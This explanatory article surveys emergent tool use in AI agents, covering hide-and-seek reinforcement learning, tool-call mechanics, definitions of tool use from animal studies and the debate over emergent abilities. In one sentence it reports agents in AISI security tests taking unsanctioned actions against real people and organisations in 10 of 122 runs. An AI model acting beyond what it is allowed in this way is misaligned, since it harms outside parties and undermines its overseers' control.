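# Emergent Tool Use and Self-Directed Action in Learning AI Systems

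## Background: agents, rewards and tools

An AI system shows emergent tool use when it uses an object, program or service as a means to an end, although its training neither directly rewarded nor demonstrated that use. Its action is self-directed when it selects the steps, subgoals or goals without instruction. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a simulated game of hide-and-seek that illustrates both. The team of hiders gained a point at each moment when no seeker could see any of them and lost a point at each moment when a seeker could. The play area held movable boxes, but moving them earned no points. After about 25 million rounds, the hiders were pushing boxes together or against walls, locking them in place and sheltering behind them. OpenAI, where most of the researchers worked, wrote that it had not known its environment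 supported some of the strategies that appeared in the game.

The hiders may have discovered that a box can block a line of sight, or only that a certain sequence of movements tends to come before a reward. It is also unclear in what sense they acted by themselves, since the researchers had chosen the reward, supplied the boxes and built in the ability to grab and lock them. The same uncertainties apply to the AI systems of 2026, which use web browsers and command lines instead of boxes.

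### Agents and reinforcement learning

An agent is an AI system that repeatedly observes a situation, acts on it and observes the result. An observation is the information the agent receives at one moment, and it usually covers only part of the world. In hide-and-seek, for example, a hider receives the position and speed of other players and objects only if they are in its line of sight and inside a 135-degree cone in front of it. An action is a move the agent can make. A hider can push itself in some direction, turn, grab the closest object and lock an object in place, all in the same time step. An episode is one complete run, which in hide-and-seek lasts 240 time steps. The seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

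A policy is the learned rule an agent uses to choose its next action. *Part 1* of OpenAI's online introduction to the field likens the policy to the agent's brain, and researchers often write "policy" where they mean "agent". The hiders' policy is a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights (about 1.6 million in the standard version of the experiment). The network takes in observations and outputs a probability for each possible action. The agent then picks an action at random according to those probabilities, so it does not always do the same thing in the same situation.

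A reward is a number that measures how good or bad the current situation is, according to a rule the designers write. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which behaviour that earns reward becomes more likely.

Suppose a hider stands next to a box and has only two options, to grab it or to walk on. The policy stores a preference for each, g for grabbing and w for walking, and converts the preferences into a probability:

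P(grab) = exp(g) / (exp(g) + exp(w))

Both preferences start at 0, so each action has a probability of 50%. The hider happens to grab the box, the round goes well, and the reward R is +1. Lately the hider has won about as often as it has lost, so its average reward B is 0. The training rule now raises the preference for the chosen action, and lowers the other, by

α × (R − B) × (1 − P)

where P is the probability that the chosen action had beforehand and α is a small number that sets the speed of learning. With α = 0.1 the change is 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. So g becomes 0.05, w becomes −0.05, and the probability of grabbing the box next time is 52.5%. If the hider had walked on and lost, with a reward of −1, the same rule would have produced the same shift.

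Grabbing becomes more probable because a better-than-average result followed it, not because anyone marked it as the correct answer. In a single round, that result may well be luck, because the seekers may have gone the other way and the box may have made no difference. Training therefore takes many rounds, over which lucky and unlucky coincidences roughly cancel and the actions that help become steadily more probable.

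Real training differs from this sketch in two ways that matter later. The algorithm adjusts the weights of a whole network instead of two stored preferences, so a change that it makes for one situation carries over to similar ones. And rewards often arrive late. Hiders receive zero reward during the preparation phase, which is when shelter-building does the most good. To credit an early action for a late result, the algorithm works with the return, the sum of all the rewards that follow, in which each reward usually counts for less the further off it lies:

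return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

For instance, if the discount factor γ is 0.99, a point that arrives 96 steps later counts for about 0.38 of a point. In hide-and-seek, a separate network called the critic learns to predict this return, and its prediction serves roughly the same purpose as the average B above.

Reinforcement can strengthen only what an agent has already tried, so the policy's randomness matters because it makes the agent explore. Some uses of a tool require a long chain of correct moves before any reward arrives, and random exploration may never produce the whole chain. Baker and colleagues note that exploration can be hard for this reason when agents learn to use tools. Earlier researchers had usually addressed the problem by explicitly rewarding agents for interacting with the tools.

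### Self-play

Self-play means training an agent against copies of itself. In the main hide-and-seek experiments, all hiders and seekers shared one set of weights, but each acted on its own observations.

Self-play solves a problem that follows from the arithmetic above. If a hider faces an opponent too strong to beat, it loses every round whatever it does, so R and B both equal −1, their difference is zero, and the policy stops changing. The same happens if the opponent is so weak that the hider wins every round. A copy of the agent is always an opponent of about the right strength, because it improves as the agent improves. Nobody has to write a series of harder exercises, since each side's progress gives the other side a new problem. Researchers call such a sequence of problems an autocurriculum. By 2019 self-play had already produced superhuman players of backgammon, Go, Dota and StarCraft.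 Baker and colleagues remark that those games are rather abstract and remote from the physical world, which was part of their reason for building one with boxes and ramps.

### Language models

Most agents now in practical use start from a language model, a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each word or word fragment that might come next. The model can produce sentences, computer code or anything else that people write down by repeatedly drawing one fragment and adding it to the text.

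Developers build such a model in stages. In pre-training, they run a very large amount of text through the network and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. This stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but hasn't been specifically trained to follow instructions or finish tasks. Developers then refine it in post-training, where they may use supervised fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples) or reinforcement learning. The reward in reinforcement learning sometimes reflects human judgements of the model's answers. For mathematics and programming, it can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer is right or the code passes its tests.

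The terms used for hide-and-seek apply fairly well to language models. The policy is the model, the observation is the text so far, and an action is the next fragment (or, more coarsely, the next whole message). An episode is one attempt at a task. When the model writes a program that passes its tests, training raises the probability of the fragments in that attempt, including any intermediate reasoning the model wrote, which researchers call its chain of thought.

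One large difference is that the hiders began with crude running and had no examples of shelters to draw on, whereas a base model has already trained on a vast amount of human writing when its reinforcement learning begins. That writing includes many accounts of people using calculators, search engines and programming tools. If a language-model agent finds a use for a tool that nobody rewarded, the idea may have come from the pre-training text, so it is harder to establish that the agent discovered it than it was for the hiders.

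### Tool calls

A language model by itself produces text and nothing else. It can act on the world only because other software reads some of that text as a request. Anthropic, in *How tool use works*, its guide for developers who build on its Claude models, puts the point flatly: "The model never runs anything on its own." A tool call, with Anthropic's example of a question about the weather, goes like this:

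1. A developer sends the model a list of tools along with the user's question, "What's the weather in San Francisco?" Each entry in the list gives the tool's name, a description of what it does, and the form that its input must take.
2. The model writes a request instead of an answer. In the format that Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* lays down, the request contains an identifier, the name of the tool and the input, in this case the name of the city.
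3. Software outside the model reads the request and runs the operation, here by querying a weather service.
4. The software adds the result to the conversation, with the identifier attached so that the result matches the request.
5. The model continues from the longer text. It may write its answer, or it may write another request, and then the cycle starts again.

When this loop repeats many times, the language model becomes an agent in the sense defined above, because its requests are actions and the results are observations. Developers call the software around the model "scaffolding". It often includes some form of memory so the agent can keep track of a long task.

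The developer chooses which tools the model can call, and the outside software can refuse or record any request. The model decides when to call a tool and with what input. How much freedom this gives the model depends on the tool. A weather service does one thing, but a command line can start any other program on the machine that the agent has permission to run. A developer who grants access to a command line therefore also grants access to many other tools, most of which nobody listed or thought about.

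Much of this behaviour is not emergent. For some common tools, including the command line, file editing and browser control, Anthropic trained its models on thousands of successful examples that used exactly the interface developers now see. The survey *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three methods for getting a model to use tools. Prompting provides instructions and examples in the text without changing the model's weights. Supervised learning trains the model to imitate recorded tool calls. Reward-driven learning lets the model try different actions and reinforces those that lead to success, which can teach it when a tool is worth calling. This last method leaves the most room for behaviour that no one demonstrated, and it has attracted increasing research since 2024.

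### Sandboxes and benchmarks

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which an agent's actions run, so that a mistaken or harmful command can do damage only there. Sandboxes vary in how isolated they are. The *Incident Report* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes security tests in which virtual machines (computers simulated in software) separated the agents from the institute's other systems but let them use the open internet. The institute allowed this so that the agents could download the tools they needed.

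A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems. Early benchmarks for tool-using models checked whether a call had the right form and inputs. Later ones, as Hu and colleagues recount, score whether the agent completes a whole task in an interactive environment, and some recent ones also check whether it follows safety rules while doing so. High scores need careful interpretation because test questions can end up in the training data, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns of a gap between benchmark results and usefulness in real work. Benchmarks are also limited for studying self-directed action because they set the task in advance. They can measure what a system does when asked, but they give much less information about what it would do unasked.

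### Agents at the end of 2026

By December 2026 tool use is routine. Web search, code execution and control of a desktop or browser are standard options that developers can switch on or connect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published in August, describes agents as rapidly becoming more powerful, more common and more important to the economy. It also reports mounting incidents and a general lack of standard safety practices among those who build and run them. Because there is now little doubt that systems can use the tools they are given, researchers have more reason to ask which uses a system finds without being told, and which of those it pursues without being asked. In July 2026, in the security tests mentioned above, AISI found agents taking unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, though under deliberately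 permissive conditions and with some of the usual safety filters switched off.

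## What counts as using a tool

Researchers who study animals have argued about the meaning of "tool use" for more than half a century, and the definitions that engineers use for robots and software mostly come from theirs. Under some of the stricter definitions, the hiders who sheltered behind boxes did not use tools.

### Definitions from the study of animals

In 1970 the primatologist Jane van Lawick-Goodall defined tool use as the use of an external object as "a functional extension ..." to reach an immediate goal. The idea is clear, but it gives an observer little to check. Two years later John Alcock tried to be more specific by requiring that the animal manipulate an inanimate object its own body had not produced, and so become better at changing the form or position of something else.

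Benjamin Beck's book *Animal Tool Behavior* (1980) repaired several faults in these. Captive apes throw faeces at people, and a chimpanzee once hit another with the dead body of a monkey, so Beck dropped the demand that tools be inanimate and made outside the body, as Qin, Brawer and Scassellati (2023) recount in *Robot tool use*. Beck also let a tool change the "condition" of its target, to cover animals that clean or scratch themselves. The resulting definition has four conditions:

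1. The tool is an external object, unattached to its surroundings.
2. The user holds or carries it during use or just before.
3. With it, the user more efficiently alters the form, position or condition of another object, another organism or itself.
4. The user is responsible for orienting the tool properly and effectively.

These conditions exclude a chimpanzee that pounds a nut on rocky ground, since it holds the nut and not the rock. In *On animals and tools* (2012), an article for Oxford University Press, the computer scientist Robert St. Amant noted that breaking an egg with a handheld rock is tool use but cracking it on a fixed surface is not, even if the forces are equal.

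St. Amant, who came to the question from robotics, and his student Thomas Horton tested Beck's conditions on awkward cases, some real and some invented. In *Revisiting the Definition of Animal Tool Use*, St. Amant and Horton (2007) imagine a string tied to the rim of a tube, with a hook at its free end. A bird swings the hook to catch the handle of a bucket below. Beck's definition excludes this because the string is attached, although the same bird with a loose hook would qualify. They argue that what matters is how freely the animal can manipulate the object. They also thought the word "condition" was too broad, since a chimpanzee that puts on a lost hat has changed its own condition by wearing it. A wild gorilla that tested the depth of a pool with a stick learned something without altering anything of interest.

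Their replacement definition requires the user to control a freely manipulable external object, either to change a target physically through "a dynamic mechanical interaction" or to mediate the flow of information between itself and its environment or other organisms. The word "dynamic" excludes static arrangements such as nests. Beck had counted a stack of boxes that a chimpanzee climbs to reach fruit, but this definition excludes that too.

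In 2011 Robert Shumaker, Kristina Walkup and Beck published a revised version of Beck's definition. It allows a tool to be an attached object if the user can manipulate it, and requires the user to manipulate the tool directly. This definition is now the closest thing to a standard, but it is very broad. Brooks and Yamamoto (2021), in *Dog Stick Chewing*, argue that a teething puppy meets it by holding a stick between its paws and chewing it to soothe its gums.

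Mangalam and Fragaszy (2016) objected in *Transforming the body-only system into the body-plus-tool system* that traditional definitions of tool use dealt with an object's function and effect, and neglected the changing relation among body, task and environment. Their later account replaces tool use with "tooling". An animal tools when it grasps an object, so that body and object become one system, and then deliberately uses that system to produce a mechanical effect on a target. It has to keep hold of the object throughout, so throwing and dropping do not count, however much skill they take. In *Extending the Reach of Tooling Theory*, Colbourne, Auersperg and colleagues (2021) applied this test to the 201 varieties of tool use catalogued by Shumaker, Walkup and Beck, and found that only 81 passed.

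Researchers still don't agree on a definition of tool use. *A Tool for Every Job* (Crain, Giray and Abramson, 2013) compared ten prominent definitions and found no criterion shared by all of them. The most frequent, that the object be external, appeared in seven. Fewer than half of the 100 publications reviewed clearly cited the definition they used. Researchers still choose definitions to suit their own studies. *Impacted Bones* (Hurwitz, Almeida-Warren and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines tool use as the dynamic manipulation of an object outside the animal's body to help it achieve a particular goal.

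### From bodies to software

Robots have bodies, so most of the conditions for animal tool use fit them with small changes. Qin and colleagues require a robot to secure an external, inanimate object to the working end of its arm and manipulate it purposefully towards a goal. They wanted to exclude objects such as the floor a robot stands on or a refrigerator where it stores food. They dropped the requirement for dynamic interaction because they considered a container used to carry things a tool.

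The 2011 animal definition needs more adapting to fit software. *What Are Tools Anyway?* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) starts from it and defines a language model's tool as a function interface to a program that runs outside the model, with the model writing the call and its inputs. The condition that a tool be external therefore carries over easily. A model uses a tool when it sends a sum to a calculator, but not when it works out the sum in its own weights.

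A software agent cannot literally hold a tool, but holding was arguably always a stand-in for control, as St. Amant and Horton thought attachment was. An agent has control when it decides when to call a program and with what input. Orienting the tool correctly then corresponds to giving the program the correct input. St. Amant and Horton count a vulture that drops a stone at an egg and misses as using a tool, because its purpose is plain. It seems best to treat a call with the wrong input the same way, as tool use done badly.

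A definition that requires a tool to alter something is too narrow for software. Wang and colleagues sort tools by whether they perceive, act or compute, and a program that returns the current time only perceives. St. Amant and Horton's definition covers such programs because it includes a clause about information. *Reasoning and Generalization in RL* adopted their definition for work on reinforcement learning as early as 2019.

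Purpose is harder. Brooks and Yamamoto would replace the animal's "goal", which nobody can observe, with a direct and immediate benefit. But benefit alone lets in accidents. A monkey that flees through the treetops and knocks branches into its pursuer's path benefits from them, and hardly anyone would call the branches tools. Qin and colleagues go the other way and expect the agent to understand how its behaviour leads to the goal. That would make it impossible to say whether the hiders used tools until someone had established what they understood, which is one of the things researchers want to find out. (Qin and colleagues are not strict about it themselves. Their classification has a place for "non-causal" tool use, which requires no grasp of the causal relations involved.)

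With trained agents there is a middle course, which is to ask whether the behaviour occurs because of its effect. It does if training reinforced the behaviour for that effect, or if the agent's plan depends on it. This gives a working definition:

*An AI agent uses a tool when it employs something outside itself, whose application it controls, as a means to change something else or to obtain information.*

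### Hard cases

When a hider runs behind a fixed wall, the seekers can no longer see it, but the wall is not a tool because the hider has moved only itself and has no control over the wall. If the hider pushes a box into a gap and shelters behind it, the hider has controlled where the box goes, so this counts as tool use. St. Amant and Horton similarly count an orangutan that hides behind a detached branch, because the branch mediates what others can see. However, they assume that the orangutan is holding the branch, whereas a hider locks its box and lets go. A strict reader could therefore classify the finished shelter as construction, like a bird's nest. The working definition includes it as tool use, for much the same reason that Qin and colleagues accept static arrangements.

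A movable ramp poses the same problem as the chimpanzee's boxes, which St. Amant and Horton excluded partly because stacking and climbing are separate behaviours, neither of which is tool use by itself. Under the working definition, a seeker uses the ramp as a tool if it puts the ramp against a wall to climb over. If the ramp is already there, climbing it is more like walking up a hill than using a tool.

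An agent that uses a calculator is using a tool, even if the designer supplied the calculator. The designer's role affects who found the tool.

A program that the agent wrote can be a product or a tool. If a user asked for the program, it is the product of the work. St. Amant and Horton similarly treat a stone as the target of the behaviour, and not yet a tool, while a chimpanzee is knocking flakes off it. If the agent writes the program to check its own calculations, the program is a tool and writing it was tool making. Short scripts that an agent runs once and throws away are less clear, because one could equally call the interpreter (the software that runs the script) the tool and the script its input. A function that the agent saves and calls again is a better example of a made tool.

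A data store in which an agent leaves messages counts as a tool because it is external, the agent controls what goes into it, and the messages carry information to another agent or to the same agent in a later session. It cannot count as tooling, since it involves no grasping or mechanical effect. The store is a messaging tool only if the agent writes the messages to inform someone. If an agent writes a routine log entry that another agent happens to read later, the log is not a messaging tool for the agent that wrote it.

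The literature disagrees most about whether an agent counts as a tool when another agent gives it a job. Qin and colleagues exclude other robots, leaving them to the study of multi-agent systems, and St. Amant and Horton set "social tool use" aside. But Wang and colleagues accept specialised language models as tools, and *Scaffolded Language Models with Language Supervision for Mixed-Autonomy* (2024), a survey, even counts a request to the user as tool use. Control seems to be the right criterion. A translation model that takes in one text and returns another is about as controllable as a calculator, whereas an agent that chooses its own steps, and perhaps calls its own tools, determines much of the result. "Delegation" is a better word for using such an agent, though the boundary is gradual.

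### Affordances

An affordance, a term from the psychologist James Gibson, is what an object allows a given agent to do. The same object can therefore have different affordances for different agents. In hide-and-seek, any player that can push a loose box can use it to block a doorway. Once the hiders have locked the box, it no longer has this affordance for the seekers, who cannot unlock it. Qin and colleagues describe an affordance as a three-way relation between an action, an object and an effect, which in this example are pushing, the box and the blocked doorway.

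Software also has affordances, which depend partly on permissions. For example, an agent can delete a file from the command line only if its account is allowed to. Designers list some affordances in the description they supply with each tool, but the tool may well have others. An agent can learn of these only by trying the tool, reasoning about it, or drawing on what it knows of similar programs.

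Cabrera-Álvarez and Clayton (2020), in *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids*, point out that some animals may learn an object's affordances, or what it is good for, by themselves or from others, without any more advanced reasoning. Recognising an affordance is not enough to exploit it. Research reviewed in *Involvement of Technical Reasoning More Than Functional Knowledge* found that three-year-olds are better at picking out the right ready-made tool than at using it to get a toy out of a box.

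### Using, discovering, innovating and making

An agent can use a tool without having found it, and find one without being able to build it. Four terms keep these abilities apart:

- Tool use is applying the tool, however the agent came to know of it.
- Tool discovery is finding, without being told, that something available can serve as a tool for the task at hand.
- Tool innovation is working out what sort of tool would solve a problem when no suitable one is available.
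- Tool making is building or modifying the tool.

Collis, Kinghorn and Buckley (2023), in *Understanding Tool Discovery and Tool Innovation Using Active Inference*, made similar distinctions with a simulated robot. They use "discovery" in a narrower sense than here, only for lucky finds that the agent then repeats. The robot can move between only two rooms and has to reach a reward in one of the rooms around them. A tool in the left room extends its reach vertically, and a tool in the right room extends it horizontally. Rewards in the corners require both tools joined together.

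When the researchers gave the robot a complete model of how its actions change the world, it went straight to the shortest solution, so it used tools without discovering anything. In a second version, the robot did not know what its actions would do. It explored until it found the right tool, then repeated what had worked. Even after learning each tool separately, it had to learn about the joined tool from scratch. In a third version, the robot represented tools by their affordances, and before it found the missing tool, it could infer what properties that tool must have. The researchers had built in this representation, so the simulation shows that it makes innovation possible but not how an agent would acquire it.

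Children can use a tool well before they can invent one. In the hook task, a child has to get a small bucket out of a tall transparent tube by bending the end of a straight piece of wire or pipe cleaner into a hook. *Spontaneous innovation of hook-bending and unbending in orangutans (Pongo abelii)* recounts that only about 5% of children under five manage this unaided, and about half of eight-year-olds. Yet most four-year-olds choose the hooked wire when offered a hooked and a straight one. They are also able to do the bending. In the version described in *Individual differences in children's innovative problem-solving*, children first practise bending pipe cleaners around a pen, and those who fail the task watch an experimenter make a hook and then try again. From about age three, children can generally make a working tool after a demonstration, but they invent one only from about five.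 The task accepts only one solution, so it may underestimate how inventive children are in general.

New Caledonian crows are expert users of sticks, and some wild populations also cut barbed, tapering tools from pandanus leaves. *The flexible, the stereotyped and the in-between* (Colbourne and Auersperg, 2025) reports that captive adults already skilled with sticks do not make pandanus tools when simply given the leaves. Skill in using one tool evidently doesn't enable them to make another. The most famous case of innovation is a captive crow called Betty, who bent a wire into a hook when no ready-made hook was available. Researchers have since found that wild crows bend their stick tools, so Betty may have been following an inherited routine. Even if she was, Colbourne and Auersperg argue, she applied it to a new material and for a new purpose.

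Bruce, a kea (a New Zealand parrot), discovered how to use a tool without making one. He has no upper beak and preens with pebbles instead. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes 20 hours of observation in which he applied the pebble to his body about 94% of the times he picked one up. When he dropped a pebble, he nearly always fetched it or a similar one. No other kea in the study preened this way. Bruce chose small pebbles but did not need to shape them.

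Studies of brain-injured patients bear on a related distinction, between knowing what a familiar tool is for and working out how an unfamiliar one could help. *Tool use disorders after left brain damage* (Baumard, Osiurak and colleagues, 2014) pooled 36 studies. Patients with damage to the left side of the brain scored on average 13 percentage points below healthy people with familiar tools, and 18 points below with novel mechanical problems. Patients with semantic dementia, who lose their knowledge of what things are for, can show the opposite pattern, struggling with familiar tools but still solving mechanical problems. This evidence is limited because the five-point difference between the left-brain patients' two deficits is small, healthy people often scored near the maximum, and left-brain patients who failed the novel problems also had trouble with familiar tools. Baumard and colleagues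 conclude that the two kinds of knowledge can partly compensate for each other. An AI system's competent use of a well-known tool is therefore poor evidence that it could work out how to use an unfamiliar one.

### Is a tool call only the choice of an action?

An obvious objection is that an agent is not using a tool when it calls a program that a designer has supplied. In reinforcement learning, a tool call is one more action, and the policy selects it just as it selects "turn left". The agent would then resemble a rat that presses a lever for food in a laboratory box, which Beck did not accept as a tool user.

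But the same argument would rule out animal tool use. A chimpanzee that cracks a nut with a stone also selects actions when it moves its arm, and the stone is still a tool. Whether something is a tool depends on what it does for the agent. A calculator, whether it is a physical device or a few lines of code, does arithmetic that the agent would otherwise have to do itself, perhaps less reliably. The rat's lever differs from most software tools in an important way, because the rat can only press it. An agent that calls a calculator also has to supply the right sum, and can use the answer to decide what to do next.

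If function is what counts, taking the form of a tool call is not enough either. The survey of scaffolded language models includes a "thinking tool", which the model calls in order to reason. The model still does the reasoning, so unless the software stores or processes the text in some useful way, nothing outside the agent contributes to the result, and the working definition excludes the thinking tool.

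The objection has some force on the question of where the agent ends and its tools begin. Wang and colleagues note that what counts as a tool for a program-writing model depends on which actions one treats as basic. One could count the functions built into the programming language, only libraries that the model has to import, or only functions written for a special task. There is no single correct answer, so anyone comparing two systems has to draw the line in the same place for both.

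Some kinds of tool use demand much less of the user than others. Osiurak and Heinke (2018), in *Looking for Intoolligence*, distinguish assistive, arbitrary and free tool use in humans. *Tool Learning with Foundation Models* (2023) illustrates these with walking under a rain shelter, operating a smartphone, and choosing suitable implements to cook a new dish. The shelter would not meet the working definition, because the walker does not control it. Calling a supplied program according to its documentation is most like operating the phone. An agent with a command line and no instructions about which programs to run is closer to the cook, and has far more opportunity to discover a tool for itself.

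## What makes tool use emergent

Researchers call a behaviour "emergent" for at least four reasons: training did not directly reward it, training did not demonstrate it, the designers did not foresee it, or it appeared abruptly as systems grew. The definition of emergent tool use given earlier uses only the first two. The four are easy to confuse because several tend to apply at once in famous cases, but each needs a different kind of evidence.

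"Emergent" also has an older, wider meaning. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, an explainer from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the study of complex systems uses the word for systems that cannot be explained just by looking at their parts. That is true of any large neural network, so this meaning cannot distinguish one case of tool use from another.

### Reward, demonstration and surprise

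Any behaviour that reinforcement learning sustains earns reward somehow, so whether tool use is emergent depends on what counts as rewarding it directly. A workable test is whether the agent would have received the same reward for the same result without the tool. A hider behind a fixed wall gets the same point as a hider behind a box it has pushed into place, so the reward is for being hidden, not for using boxes. In a simulated game, this can be checked by reading the reward rule. It is harder to check with language models, because people often grade the answers and may have come to prefer those that involve a search or a calculation. Researchers would then have to test whether graders give different scores to equally good answers when only one of them used a tool.

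Ruling out demonstration requires knowing what was in the training data. The hiders had no examples. A base language model that writes a request to a calculator has never received a reward, but its tool use was still demonstrated, because it trained on many programs that do arithmetic. If an agent instead started from random movements and earned a point each time it picked up a hammer, its tool use would be rewarded but not demonstrated.

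Surprise at a behaviour shows how well people understand a system, which matters for safety, but it is weak evidence of how the system acquired the behaviour. The best evidence that designers did not foresee something is a prediction they recorded before training, and the next best is their own later account. Baker and colleagues write that they expected hide-and-seek to end once the hiders had learned to lock the ramps away, and were surprised when the seekers began riding on top of boxes. The simulation allowed this because agents could push themselves along even when they were not on the ground. Anyone who reruns the experiment now will expect the seekers to ride boxes, although the new seekers, like the original ones, will be neither rewarded for it nor shown how to do it. A programmer who accidentally leaves a reward for touching boxes in the code may be astonished by the result, even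 though direct reward explains all of it.

### Abrupt abilities

The idea that abilities appear abruptly comes mainly from research on language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could have predicted it by extending the trend from the smaller models. Typically, performance stays near chance up to some size and then rises well above it. On a test of simple arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 models stayed close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters (weights), and Google's LaMDA models until 68 billion. For three-digit addition alone, the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives accuracies of 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

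Wei and colleagues also applied the term "emergent" to techniques. Fine-tuning a model to write out its intermediate steps helped with eight-digit addition only in models with at least 40 million parameters. The benefit was abrupt in their sense, but the researchers had trained the models on demonstrations of these steps.

In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps came from the way researchers keep score. Suppose a task takes L steps, each succeeds with probability p, and the model gets credit only if every step is right. If the steps succeed or fail independently of each other,

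P(whole task) = p^L

For a task of ten steps this gives:

| Success at each step | Average number of wrong steps | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 4.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 3.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

The number of wrong steps falls steadily, while the share of tasks completed barely moves at first and then rises sharply. In their model, p rises smoothly with the number of parameters N, as exp(−(N/c)^α), where c is a positive constant and α is negative, so p approaches 1 as N grows. A small test exaggerates the effect. A model that solves 0.6% of problems will more often than not score zero on a set of 100, and so appear to lack the ability.

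Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on multiplication and addition with GPT-3 models. When they rescored the same answers by the number of wrong digits, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they added test problems, even the small models turned out to be better than chance. They also examined the abilities others had labelled emergent in BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests. Over 92% of these appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Wei and colleagues had already warned that exact-match scoring could disguise gradual gains, but they thought this was an incomplete explanation.

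The arithmetic changes what we can infer about the model from a jump in performance, but the jump still matters because a smooth gain in skill can sharply increase what people can do with the system. If an agent needs ten correct tool calls to book a flight, eight correct ones are no use to the traveller. With a success rate of 0.80 per call, such an agent is close to useless, but at 0.95 it is worth trying.

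The reply also did not explain every case. Berti and colleagues point out that counting wrong digits is an odd way to grade arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. Performance on some tasks, including modular arithmetic and French-to-English translation, also jumped under scoring that gives partial credit.

Later work has compared different training runs of the same model, not just models of different sizes. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small models on addition from hundreds of random seeds, the starting numbers that fix a network's initial weights and the order of its data, and then tested them on longer sums than any in training. At many sizes the runs fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not, with few in between. As the models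 grew, the share of successful runs rose fairly smoothly. But a researcher who trains only one model at each size, as is usual, will see a jump wherever one run fails and the run at the next size succeeds. The two groups remained visible when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so scoring alone did not create them.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, studied what changes inside a model during such jumps. They took language models of five sizes, with ten seeds each, and tracked when in training each model became able to continue a repeated string. Every model with at least 160 million parameters learned to do this, but some smaller ones never did. Among these larger models, the timing was unpredictable, though it came earlier on average as size increased. The change coincided with new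 attention patterns, which determine what earlier parts of the text the network draws on. When the researchers copied these patterns into a version of the same model saved just before the jump, it could do most of what the later version could. They also trained a small network only on one artificial puzzle, and its error also fell suddenly after long plateaus, which suggests that learning can be abrupt even when a system practises exactly the task on which it is tested.

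*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still presents the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Evidence from many seeds suggests that single runs can jump while the odds of success change gradually. Berti and colleagues also describe Sun and Wang's study of several thousand publicly ranked models, which found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This may be the same effect, since averaging over many models would hide jumps in individual ones.

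In *Large Language Models and Emergence*, Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025) argue that the dispute is about the wrong thing. In physics, fluid dynamics describes water by its pressure and flow without tracking each molecule, and nothing about this has to be sudden or surprising. They would reserve "emergence" for cases where a network has formed a comparably compact internal description and uses it to perform the task. One promising case they give is a network trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, which appeared to have formed an internal representation of the board. They hesitate even there, because another study found something closer to many separate rules of thumb, and the evidence that the network relied on the board representation was weak.

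This standard is much harder to meet than the absence of reward and demonstration. Baherwani and colleagues provide some evidence of the right type, because they changed a model's internals and the ability appeared, although a set of attention patterns is not obviously a compact description of anything. For the hiders, Baker and colleagues report how far boxes moved, how many the agents locked and how well the agents did on other tasks. None of this establishes that the network represented a box as something to hide behind, so the best-known example of emergent tool use has not been shown to be emergent by the standard of Krakauer and colleagues.

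### The chimpanzees and the pigeons

Psychologists argued over a similar question long before neural networks existed. From 1913 Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife, work he described in *The Mentality of Apes*. One reason he gives for choosing apes, in a passage reproduced in *Animal Cognition*, is that human adults seldom do simple things for the first time. In one experiment he fixed a banana out of reach in the corner of a room and left a wooden crate about 2.5 metres from the spot beneath it. All six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed. One then paced about for several minutes, suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the spot, climbed on it and tore the banana down. Köhler attributed such solutions to insight because they came suddenly after a pause and ran smoothly to the end, whereas trial and error would be expected to produce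 gradual improvement.

Little is known about what the chimpanzees had done before they met the crate. Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues (1984), in *'Insight' in the pigeon*, avoided this problem by using pigeons, which normally neither push objects towards targets nor climb on them to reach other objects. They taught each bird these two skills separately. With food as a reward, the bird learned to push a small box towards a green spot that appeared at random places along the wall, which took between one and eight weeks. It also learned to climb onto a box fixed to the floor and peck a toy banana overhead. The researchers also left each bird alone with the banana out of reach until it stopped jumping and flying at it.

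In the test, the banana hung out of reach, the box stood somewhere else and there was no green spot. The first three birds stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then, rather suddenly, each began pushing the box towards the banana, stopped beneath it, climbed up and pecked. The researchers had never rewarded them for pushing the box towards the banana, and had trained them not to push it when the green spot was absent.

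Other birds had only some of the training. Two had learned to climb and peck but not to push, and they left the box where it was. Two had not learned to climb, and they never reached the banana, even with the box directly below it. Two more had learned to push, but not towards a target, and they pushed the box all over the floor. One of these happened to stop in the right place after more than 14 minutes, then climbed up and pecked.

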